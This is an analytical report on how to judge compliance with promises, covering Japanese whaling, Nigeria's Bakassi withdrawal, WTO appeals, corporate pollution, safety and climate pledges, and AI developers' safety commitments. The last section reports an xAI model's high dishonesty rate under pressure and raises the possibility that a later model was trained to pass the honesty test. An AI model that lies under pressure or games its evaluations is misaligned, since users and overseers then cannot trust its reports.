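Japan said it would obey a ruling on whaling, and then spent five years changing the arrangements around it. The International Whaling Commission, which operates under a 1946 treaty, has banned commercial whaling since the mid-1980s. But the treaty lets members issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Under its Antarctic research programme, JARPA II, Japan aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, and it sold the meat. Australia sued in 2010.

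In March 2014 the ICJ ruled against Japan's research whaling programme by 12 votes to 4. It accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly count as research, but held that the programme's design and scale were not reasonable for its stated aims. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the programme's permits and issue no more under it. It did not forbid all research whaling, but said it expected Japan to consider its reasoning before issuing any new permits.

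Japan said at once that it was disappointed but would abide by the judgment, because it valued the rule of law. Observers could learn little from this, since a government already planning a way around the ruling would have said the same. Not every losing government promises to comply, as Nigeria's first reaction to the Bakassi judgment shows.

Japan then cancelled the next Antarctic hunt and sent ships that only observed whales. It had killed 251 minke whales there the season before, so it gave up something by complying. The sacrifice was modest, though, because demand for whale meat had fallen, the hunt relied on subsidies and protesters' ships had disrupted it for years. Japan would have cancelled the hunt whether it meant to honour the ruling or needed a year to design a replacement.

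After the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic whaling programme in 2014, Japan replaced it with NEWREP-A, which set a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. Japan said it had designed the new programme to meet the Court's criticisms, and the target was about 60% lower. But experts who reviewed the plan for the International Whaling Commission weren't persuaded that the research required killing whales. The fleet sailed in December 2015 and caught all 333, more than it had taken in any of the last four seasons of the old programme. This looks rather like compliance for show, but a government that sincerely believed the Court had objected only to the old design would also have drawn up a better one.

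The ICJ could have decided which description was right. In October 2015, two months before the fleet sailed, Japan excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Japan explained that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has more suitable procedures for such disputes, including the use of scientific experts. The reason was respectable and Japan was free to change its declaration, but the change also closed the route that Australia had used, just before a new programme that Australia was likely to challenge. Of all Japan's steps, this is the hardest to reconcile with confidence that the new hunt met the Court's standard. The United States did something similar in 2005, when it withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had brought the *Avena* case.

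Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling commission, a few months after members voted down its proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. It pointed out that the 1946 treaty was meant to support an orderly whaling industry as well as to conserve whales, and said the commission no longer accommodated the first aim. Japan left in June 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

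A government that only wanted to keep up appearances could have stayed in the International Whaling Commission and continued to call its hunt research. Japan instead left, openly rejecting the ban on commercial whaling and giving up the hunt that Australia had sued to stop. But that hunt had become expensive, so ending it is weak evidence that Japan respected the judgment. Japan complied with the wording of the ruling throughout. The ruling's clearest effects were one season without a catch and a lower target afterwards, and nobody can say how much it contributed to the decision to leave.

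### Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi

Nigeria's record began much worse. Soon after the October 2002 judgment, its government accepted the parts it liked and called others unacceptable. It said it couldn't give up Bakassi without amending the constitution, which listed the country's territory. President Olusegun Obasanjo said that "what may be legally right may not be politically expedient". Some politicians and local groups called for war if necessary. An observer in 2003 could reasonably have concluded that Nigeria would cite the law only when a ruling favoured it.

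But the two countries had already begun to carry out the rest of the judgment. A UN commission that both had requested helped them exchange villages along the border and mark the line on the ground. In June 2006, after long mediation by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, they signed an agreement on Bakassi. It set a timetable for withdrawal and created a committee to monitor it. Britain, France, Germany and the United States signed as witnesses. Nigerian troops began to leave that August, and Nigeria handed over the remaining areas in 2008.

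Nigeria had much to lose by complying. It was the stronger country, its soldiers already held land thought to be rich in oil, and many of the people living there considered themselves Nigerian. Obasanjo, the president who made the commitment, left office in 2007. That November the Nigerian Senate declared the transfer unconstitutional, but his successor completed it. In 2012 the government resisted pressure to ask the Court to revise the judgment before the ten-year deadline expired.

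Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi is stronger evidence than anything Japan did, because it is hard to explain without the ruling and what followed from it. The two armies had been clashing over the area for years, and bilateral talks had failed. It is less clear how much the judgment alone contributed. Nigerian troops stayed for almost four years after it, and left only once an agreement set a timetable, with monitors and powerful witnesses who would notice a delay. The agreement made a breach more embarrassing, but without the judgment, Cameroon would have had little chance of getting Nigeria to sign it.

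### Appeals that nobody can hear

Nigeria and Japan both faced final judgments, but members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can now avoid one. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel decides the case. Its report becomes binding once the members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless one side appeals. An appeal suspends adoption until the WTO's Appellate Body rules.

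The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal. The United States blocked new appointments for years, complaining among other things that the body treated its own interpretations as binding precedents, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which keeps the panel's report from becoming binding. Governments have done this more than twenty times, and trade lawyers call it appealing "into the void". Indonesia did so in 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did so after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

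Appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can't currently hear them, are lawful, but they distort any count of compliance with final rulings. Suppose a government loses 20 panel cases. It appeals 10 of them and changes nothing, and it complies with 9 of the 10 reports that members adopt. Its compliance rate is 90%, but it has changed its conduct in only 45% of the cases it lost. A scorer should record the ten appealed cases separately. They aren't breaches, because there is no final ruling, but they shouldn't be counted as untested promises either, because a panel has already found that the government broke the rules.

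A government that appeals into the void may be acting in good faith, since panels make mistakes and it may have a serious objection that only an appeal could settle. But it can show that it wants a ruling by agreeing to let someone else hear the appeal. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up an arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between them for as long as the Appellate Body can't. Japan joined in 2023. A government that joins before it knows which cases it will lose gives up the option of escaping a ruling in disputes with the other participants. If a government refuses arbitration and then appeals to the Appellate Body anyway, its perfect record of complying with final rulings deserves little weight, because it could keep rulings against it from becoming final.

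## Voluntary corporate programmes in chemicals, clothing and climate

Unlike governments in trade disputes, most companies that make voluntary pledges never have to argue their case before a panel, and many report on their own compliance. Researchers have still checked some of these pledges against pollution records, loan data and the companies' own documents.

### Faking it or muddling through

*Decoupling* means adopting a policy formally while practice continues unchanged. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who described it in 1977, argued that organisations often face outsiders with incompatible demands, and that adopting a policy on paper lets managers avoid a quarrel with any of them. The outsiders often help by not checking closely.

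Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this from *means–ends decoupling*, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little for its stated purpose. A firm that promises to test its products and doesn't fits the older idea, while means–ends decoupling describes a firm that pays for thorough tests of the wrong thing and may be entirely sincere.

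In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen asked whether companies decouple policy from practice on purpose. They studied 17 multinationals in seven industries, comparing firms of similar size in the same industry that had carried out their social responsibility policies to different degrees. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union officials, and read internal documents.

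The firms' public commitments were nearly identical. All 17 published ethical codes, mentioned the good of society in their mission statements and reported under at least part of the same international guidelines. Sixteen had joined the United Nations Global Compact, whose members promise responsible conduct and monitor themselves. The only firm that hadn't joined was among the best at putting its policies into practice.

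The firms differed in their internal practices. Crilly and colleagues looked at whether each firm tracked social and environmental targets and judged its managers by them, and whether the targets affected strategy and daily operations. One energy company linked most employees' salaries to social performance. A food and drink company with much the same public commitments had no environmental or safety targets and no such link to pay.

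The researchers concluded that managers at three firms were faking their commitment to social responsibility. All three firms had put the department responsible for it under communications or corporate relations, and one executive summed up the approach as "I do things well and I tell them even better." Outsiders couldn't easily see what the firms did, and the managers regarded social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk.

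Three other firms were carrying out their policies without a clear plan. Their managers disagreed about what the policy required, as did the outsiders pressing them, and headquarters left much of the work to local units. A campaigner who had visited one firm's factories in China thought that even its head office didn't know enough about conditions there. This firm resembles the one with the unruly distributor.

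Executives would presumably rather look muddled than dishonest, so their accounts of their motives deserve some suspicion. The department's position is better evidence, because the firms chose it before any researcher asked. Even so, the distinction is based on six firms, and the two patterns account for only a little over half of the decoupling in the sample.

A record of good practice also needs careful reading, because a company might have behaved the same way without the policy. An executive at a chemical company that carried out its policy well said the company had behaved decently for as long as he could remember and had written the policy down "because we were forced to report". The policy therefore probably changed very little about the company's behaviour.

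### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with *Responsible Care*, a programme that every member had to adopt.

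Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself every year, and the industry association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limits how far rivals may punish each other.

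Large American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. To compare them with the others, the researchers took four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of a mild solvent.
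2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit.
3. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and averaged the scores of each firm's plants.
4. They compared how fast members and non-members improved, allowing for such things as size and how dirty each firm was to begin with.

Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. This selection effect is the opposite of the one in Article VIII, where the states that signed were already inclined to comply. After joining, firms improved their scores more slowly than non-members.

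Before 1990, members of the association and other firms were cutting their total emissions at about the same rate, other things being equal. From 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members. Because the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, a member could still have truthfully advertised a large improvement.

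King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The programme may also have helped indirectly by turning campaigners' attention to firms outside it, in which case comparing members with those firms would hide a benefit.

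Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from the effect of the kind of firm that joined. In an early draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they explain that a company joins on behalf of all its plants, so conditions at one plant can bring in the others. If local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. They used such accidental memberships to estimate what the programme did.

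A draft of "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" found that the programme did not reduce pollution per employee on average. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly four years.

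That estimate assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana only through the programme. If Dow reacted by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, pollution there would rise whether or not the company had joined. So it is uncertain whether Responsible Care made pollution worse. But the two pairs of researchers used different methods, and neither found that it made members cleaner. Both measured only toxic releases, so members may have done better on other parts of the codes, such as emergency planning.

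### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify its members. The industry replied to King and Lenox that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited their research with directly helping to improve the programme.

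Certification began in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew them every three years. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with others between 1995 and 2010 and found, in preliminary results, that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic used data from 1,136 facilities and found no significant average effect on accidents either.

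One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not how much it emitted, so a plant could pass while polluting as much as before. Another is that by the time the audits began, the law already required most of what companies had promised. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

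King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a safety programme run by American nuclear power companies and backed by a government regulator. The nuclear association twice passed its findings about a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The chemical association had no comparable body to turn to.

### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked two of the factories inside against a code of conduct that European retailers used, but those audits did not cover the building's structure. After the collapse, foreign brands set up two programmes to inspect and repair their suppliers' factories.

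| | Accord on Fire and Building Safety | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eventually more than 200 brands, mostly European, and the union federations IndustriALL and UNI | Fewer than 30 brands, mostly North American, including Walmart and Gap |
| Who ran it | Brands and unions in equal numbers, with a neutral chair | A board of brand representatives and outside members |
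| Whether unions could enforce it | Yes, through binding arbitration | No |
| Factories | Roughly 1,600 | Roughly 700 |

The Accord was a hard commitment device, because a brand that broke its promise could face a claim for money from a party that wanted the repairs done. In 2016 the two union federations brought claims against two brands. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the dispute was over the brands' duties to make their suppliers finish repairs by fixed deadlines and to agree commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the work.

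Both brands settled. IndustriALL reported that one agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), and IndustriALL confirmed that the brands had met all the terms.

These cases show that the unions could make a large company pay, though $2 million comes to only about $13,000 a factory. They don't show how often brands broke the Accord, because a settlement isn't a finding of breach and the unions may have sued only where they had the strongest evidence. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers and investors could not use the outcome to judge either company.

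By late 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of the repairs they needed, and the Accord reported about 90%. These similar rates don't establish that the arbitration clause made no difference, because the two groups covered different sets of factories, which may have started in different condition. Some factories supplied brands in both groups, so each group may have counted repairs that the other had pressed for.

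A programme can also raise its completion rate by dropping the factories furthest behind on repairs. Consider a hypothetical programme in which 100 factories need ten repairs each and have finished 850 of the 1,000. If it expels ten factories that have made only two repairs each, the remaining 90 have finished 830 of 900, and the rate rises from 85% to 92% without any new repairs. Both groups cut off factories that fell too far behind, which was a reasonable way to put pressure on the others. A fairer comparison would follow every factory from its first inspection, including those that later left, and measure how long similar buildings took to make similar repairs.

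These results are still better than Responsible Care's. Engineers could see whether a factory had installed a fire door, and few of these factories would probably have made so many repairs in five years without pressure from their foreign customers. But after a disaster on that scale, brands might have applied some of that pressure even without signing anything.

### What became of the climate targets for 2020

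An engineer can inspect repairs, but outsiders usually rely on a company to tell them whether it has met a climate target. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, looked for the results of targets that 1,041 firms had promised to meet by 2020.

| What happened to the target | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met (the remainder) | 633 | 61% |
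| Missed | 88 | 9% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

Finnair's target was one of those that disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements did not mention it when 2020 came. By then, Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

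Leaving out the vanished targets gives a success rate of 88% (633 of 721 firms), which is probably too high because a firm that has met its target has every reason to announce it. Suppose that 95% of the firms that met their targets reported it. About 666 firms would then have succeeded, 33 of them without reporting it, and the other 287 silent firms would have failed. The failure rate would be 36%, not 9%. The 95% is an invented figure, and some targets may have vanished for innocent reasons such as a merger, but the true failure rate is probably well above 9%.

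The 61% figure is also imperfect evidence that the targets worked. The pandemic cut travel and production in 2020, which made many targets easier to meet, and some had never required much.

Firms faced few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 admitted failures. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* adds that they found no significant reaction in share prices, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. With so few failures, they could have missed a small reaction, and some investors may have expected the failures. Announcing targets did bring firms more favourable media coverage and better ratings, according to Altiorem's summary of the study. If companies benefit from announcing targets and face no penalty for missing them, they have little reason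 to choose targets they can meet.

### Banks that promised net zero

Many banks have promised to bring the emissions they finance to *net zero* by 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removing the same amount from the air. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses official records of European bank loans to examine whether these promises affected lending.

In an earlier version of the study, which covered 19 countries, Sastry and colleagues found that banks with a climate commitment lent less to the industries they had marked as priorities for cutting emissions, but their lending changed no differently from other banks'. The banks that made commitments were mostly the largest and those that already lent most to polluting industries, and their ratings for environmental and social conduct rose after they committed.

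Sastry and colleagues also tested whether banks can do more good by keeping polluting customers and persuading them to change, as banks often say. They found that borrowers from net-zero banks were no more likely to set emissions targets or reduce their verified emissions. The banks also did not lend more to renewable energy projects.

The study's estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects, so poor data do not explain why it did not find one. The estimates cover only the first few years of promises that run to 2050, and the banks could still change course, but a bank that intends to meet a distant target has to take early steps towards it.

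The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the banks' main joint body, did not last long enough to test them further. It began in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations. Republican politicians in the United States accused such groups of breaking competition law and boycotting oil and coal companies, and the six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. That spring the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on climate action* describes the new rules as accepting a wider range of routes to net zero. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer, and the alliance closed in October 2025 after another vote.

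Membership in the alliance was easy while it brought praise, but many banks left when it brought political trouble. Leaving didn't break a bank's own climate promise, and several banks that left said they would keep theirs. Wells Fargo also dropped its 2050 goal, in February 2025. The record therefore needs a separate entry for each bank. Membership hadn't changed European lending much, and if that is any guide, the end of the alliance may not have much effect.

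### A promise that boards did not write down

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 181 signatories promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement contained no numbers or deadlines, so nobody could check its results the way they could check those of a pollution target.

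The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita reasoned that a chief executive who meant to change a company's purpose would normally ask the board. Of the 48 companies that answered their enquiries, only one said its board had approved the decision to sign. They later read the governance documents of more than 100 signatories. Most of the companies had not changed these documents to give workers or communities more weight, and many of the documents still put shareholders first.

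Signatories replied that the statement described how they already ran their companies, so there was nothing to change, and that treating workers and customers well serves shareholders in the long run. Both points may be right for some companies, and a board can treat its workers better without amending any rules. But companies that make the first argument concede that they complied with the statement without doing anything because of it.

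### Four tests

Researchers used four tests to study these programmes, and a company can look good on one while failing another.

| Test | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with non-members | Members improve more than similar firms that promised nothing | The programme may have changed non-members too, or attracted unusual firms |
| Outcomes the firm doesn't control | Pollution, loans or repairs that somebody else measures or can check | The measure may miss part of what the firm promised |
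| Internal documents | Changes to budgets, managers' pay or board rules | A firm can change a document and ignore it, or improve without changing one |
| Silence at the deadline | Whether the firm reports the result on the date it set | A firm may have merged, or met the target and forgotten to say so |

Comparing members with non-members is more informative about a programme than about any one company. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that Responsible Care reduced pollution intensity at a small group of plants but raised it at a much larger group. Somebody deciding whether to trust a particular member would need that firm's emissions data and preferably some idea of how it pays its plant managers.

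The silence test is the easiest to apply, because an outsider can use it without access to the company. It requires a saved copy of the original promise, since a firm that quietly drops a target may well also take down the page that announced it.

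## How AI developers have kept their safety pledges

Anyone judging AI developers also needs a saved copy of the promise, because developers often revise their safety pledges, and conduct that breaks one version can comply with the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued five versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and February 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

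### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to share information about risks and to do *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model. They also promised to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*.

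At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains these promises:

- to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025;
- to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to check whether a model had crossed them;
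- in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules for which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the rules might require filters that block questions about pathogens. The Seoul text allowed the companies' approaches to "evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly. A company that later weakened its framework could therefore argue that it was still complying with the agreement.

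### Scoring what companies publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found adequate documentation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

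A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing anything about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. If six of the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security had met every indicator without disclosing it, the average would rise from 17% to about 54%.

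The researchers gave companies points for constructive steps even when the companies also did things that worked against those steps, so a point doesn't prove good conduct. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

| Commitment | Average score | Why the score can mislead |
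|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that produce neither could still get full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | Little, since publishing is what the companies promised |
| Red-teaming | 35% | A company may test its models without publishing the results |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Secrecy can be part of good security, and some signatories largely don't develop models |

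The top row again mistakenly counts untested promises as kept. A company with 13 points out of 30 would score 43%, but if four of those points were for marking sound and images it doesn't make, it would have met only 9 of the 26 indicators that apply to it, and its score should be 35%. A single company can also change these averages a lot. One version of the study gives 17% for weight security in its summary and 22.9% in its results, which is exactly the difference that scoring Palantir at 100% instead of zero would make.

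The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the September signatories averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Every company published its models' capabilities, but each had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study, and his colleagues therefore doubt how much the pledges changed. They want companies to report what they did differently because of the commitments, and they question whether promises as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

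### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that the top four companies had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers.

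The index grades a company's safety practices, not whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so their lack of a safety framework does not break them. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, did sign, and the Future of Life Institute reports that it has no published framework. This clearly breaches the Seoul promise that is easiest to check. Yet Z.ai's grade is higher than that of xAI, which has published a framework.

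Mistral, a French company, objected that the index penalises developers who release their model weights openly. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its customers decide how to deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for indicators that reward controls only a model's host can apply. But openness doesn't excuse Mistral's lack of a full framework, because it promised at Seoul to publish one, and a developer can test a model and publish its rules before releasing the weights.

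Axios also reports that Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. A company that doesn't answer may get a lower grade even if its conduct is no worse. The letter grades are therefore best read as informed opinion, and stronger evidence comes from specific cases where a company stood to lose something by keeping its word.

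### Evading, ignoring and changing the rules

The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has collected cases of companies avoiding their own safety rules. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts these cases into three groups. A company may *evade* a rule by claiming that it doesn't apply, as OpenAI did in a dispute over safeguards for its GPT-5.3-Codex model. It may also *ignore* the rule or *change* it.

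Distinguishing between evading a rule and changing it is useful because the two kinds of failure need different evidence. To show evasion, a critic has to establish what the rule meant, while showing a change only requires comparing two versions of the rule. A list of failures can't show how often companies keep their rules, because it leaves out the times they did. Checking each case against what the company wrote is also worthwhile.

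### xAI's threshold for dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments. In February 2025, just in time for the French summit, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that applied only to future models not yet in development. The company planned to release an updated version within three months. That date, 10 May, passed without one, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the Midas Project's findings. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that developers usually publish, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The full framework appeared on 20 August.

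The February deadline for xAI's safety framework came from the Seoul agreement, while the May date was xAI's own and had been described as a plan. Gallagher conflates the two in describing the update to xAI's draft as six months past a self-imposed deadline. Whether the draft met the Seoul deadline depends on whether rules that covered none of the company's existing models count as a safety framework, so "partly kept" seems fair. Updating a document takes a company little effort, so the delay is a bad sign, just as a default in good times was a bad sign to lenders.

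xAI's August framework set an unusually clear criterion for deploying a model (xAI, 2025). The model's dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most developers.

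Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, which xAI released anyway. Meeting the threshold would have delayed the product, perhaps for some time, because xAI thought its own safety training might be partly causing the high rate. The company said the result did not raise serious concerns because the model was for coding and xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

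This explanation is weak because xAI acknowledged in the same document that people could use the model for general chat, and the threshold contained no exception for coding models. Gallagher also argues that lying may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. A programmer, for example, may rely on the model's account of what it has changed.

But Gallagher is wrong to present it as an absolute bar to deployment. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI wrote that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark, such as when a model with strong hacking abilities is given to trusted defenders. In the model card, xAI didn't argue that the benefits outweighed the risk or mention the threshold, so "broken" is still the better entry. But the exception made the promise weaker than the number suggested.

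Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and trying to do so "quietly". xAI itself had published the score, although readers had to compare two documents to see the problem. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% for dishonesty, just within the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, evidently by mistake.) The threshold may have led xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI may have trained it to do well on the test, but one score isn't enough to tell which.

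### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, nearly double the 45.1% Google had reported for the previous version. The standard Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%.

According to Gallagher, Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for its Deep Think update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep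 Think had been running on this new model all along.

If so, the spokesperson's first answer was false, which would be worse than a late report. But the inference rests mainly on timing, and the rule as Gallagher quotes it requires Google to evaluate the model, not to publish the results at once. So Google may have complied, but outsiders can't check. An independent evaluator with access to Google's records could quickly settle the question by checking which model was running and when the tests took place.

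Google could probably have removed the doubt with little trouble, since a week's delay would have let it publish the new documentation first. The fairest entry for this episode is "unresolved". It is much weaker evidence of a broken pledge than the xAI episode, because xAI's own figures contradict its rule.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's policy set out *if-then* commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to Futurism, Anthropic's core promise was to stop training and refuse deployment if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards.

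The policy had already passed one moderately difficult test. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model carried little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to this misuse without something very like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate, take on extra work and accept customers' complaints about blocked questions, and a public commitment made that easier.

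Karnofsky makes a direct claim about what would have happened without the promise, which outsiders can rarely do. He worked on the policy and has an interest in its success, but he also criticises it at length, so his claim deserves some weight.

The next thresholds would have been far harder to meet. Karnofsky understood them to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the promise. It now separates the steps it will take regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals it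 describes as nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky gives several further reasons:

1. Evidence about the danger is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time. A company that stopped during that period would look as if it were crying wolf, and others would carry on.
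2. Goals that a company can reach with effort motivate its staff. Goals far out of reach lead to desperate projects or to no plan at all.
3. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. There was therefore enormous pressure to conclude that it had not, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

The third reason applies to any commitment whose maker decides when it takes effect. A heavier penalty makes the promise look stronger but makes its maker's judgement less trustworthy. Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The new policy requires outside experts to review the risk reports in some circumstances, but their verdict no longer triggers a pause.

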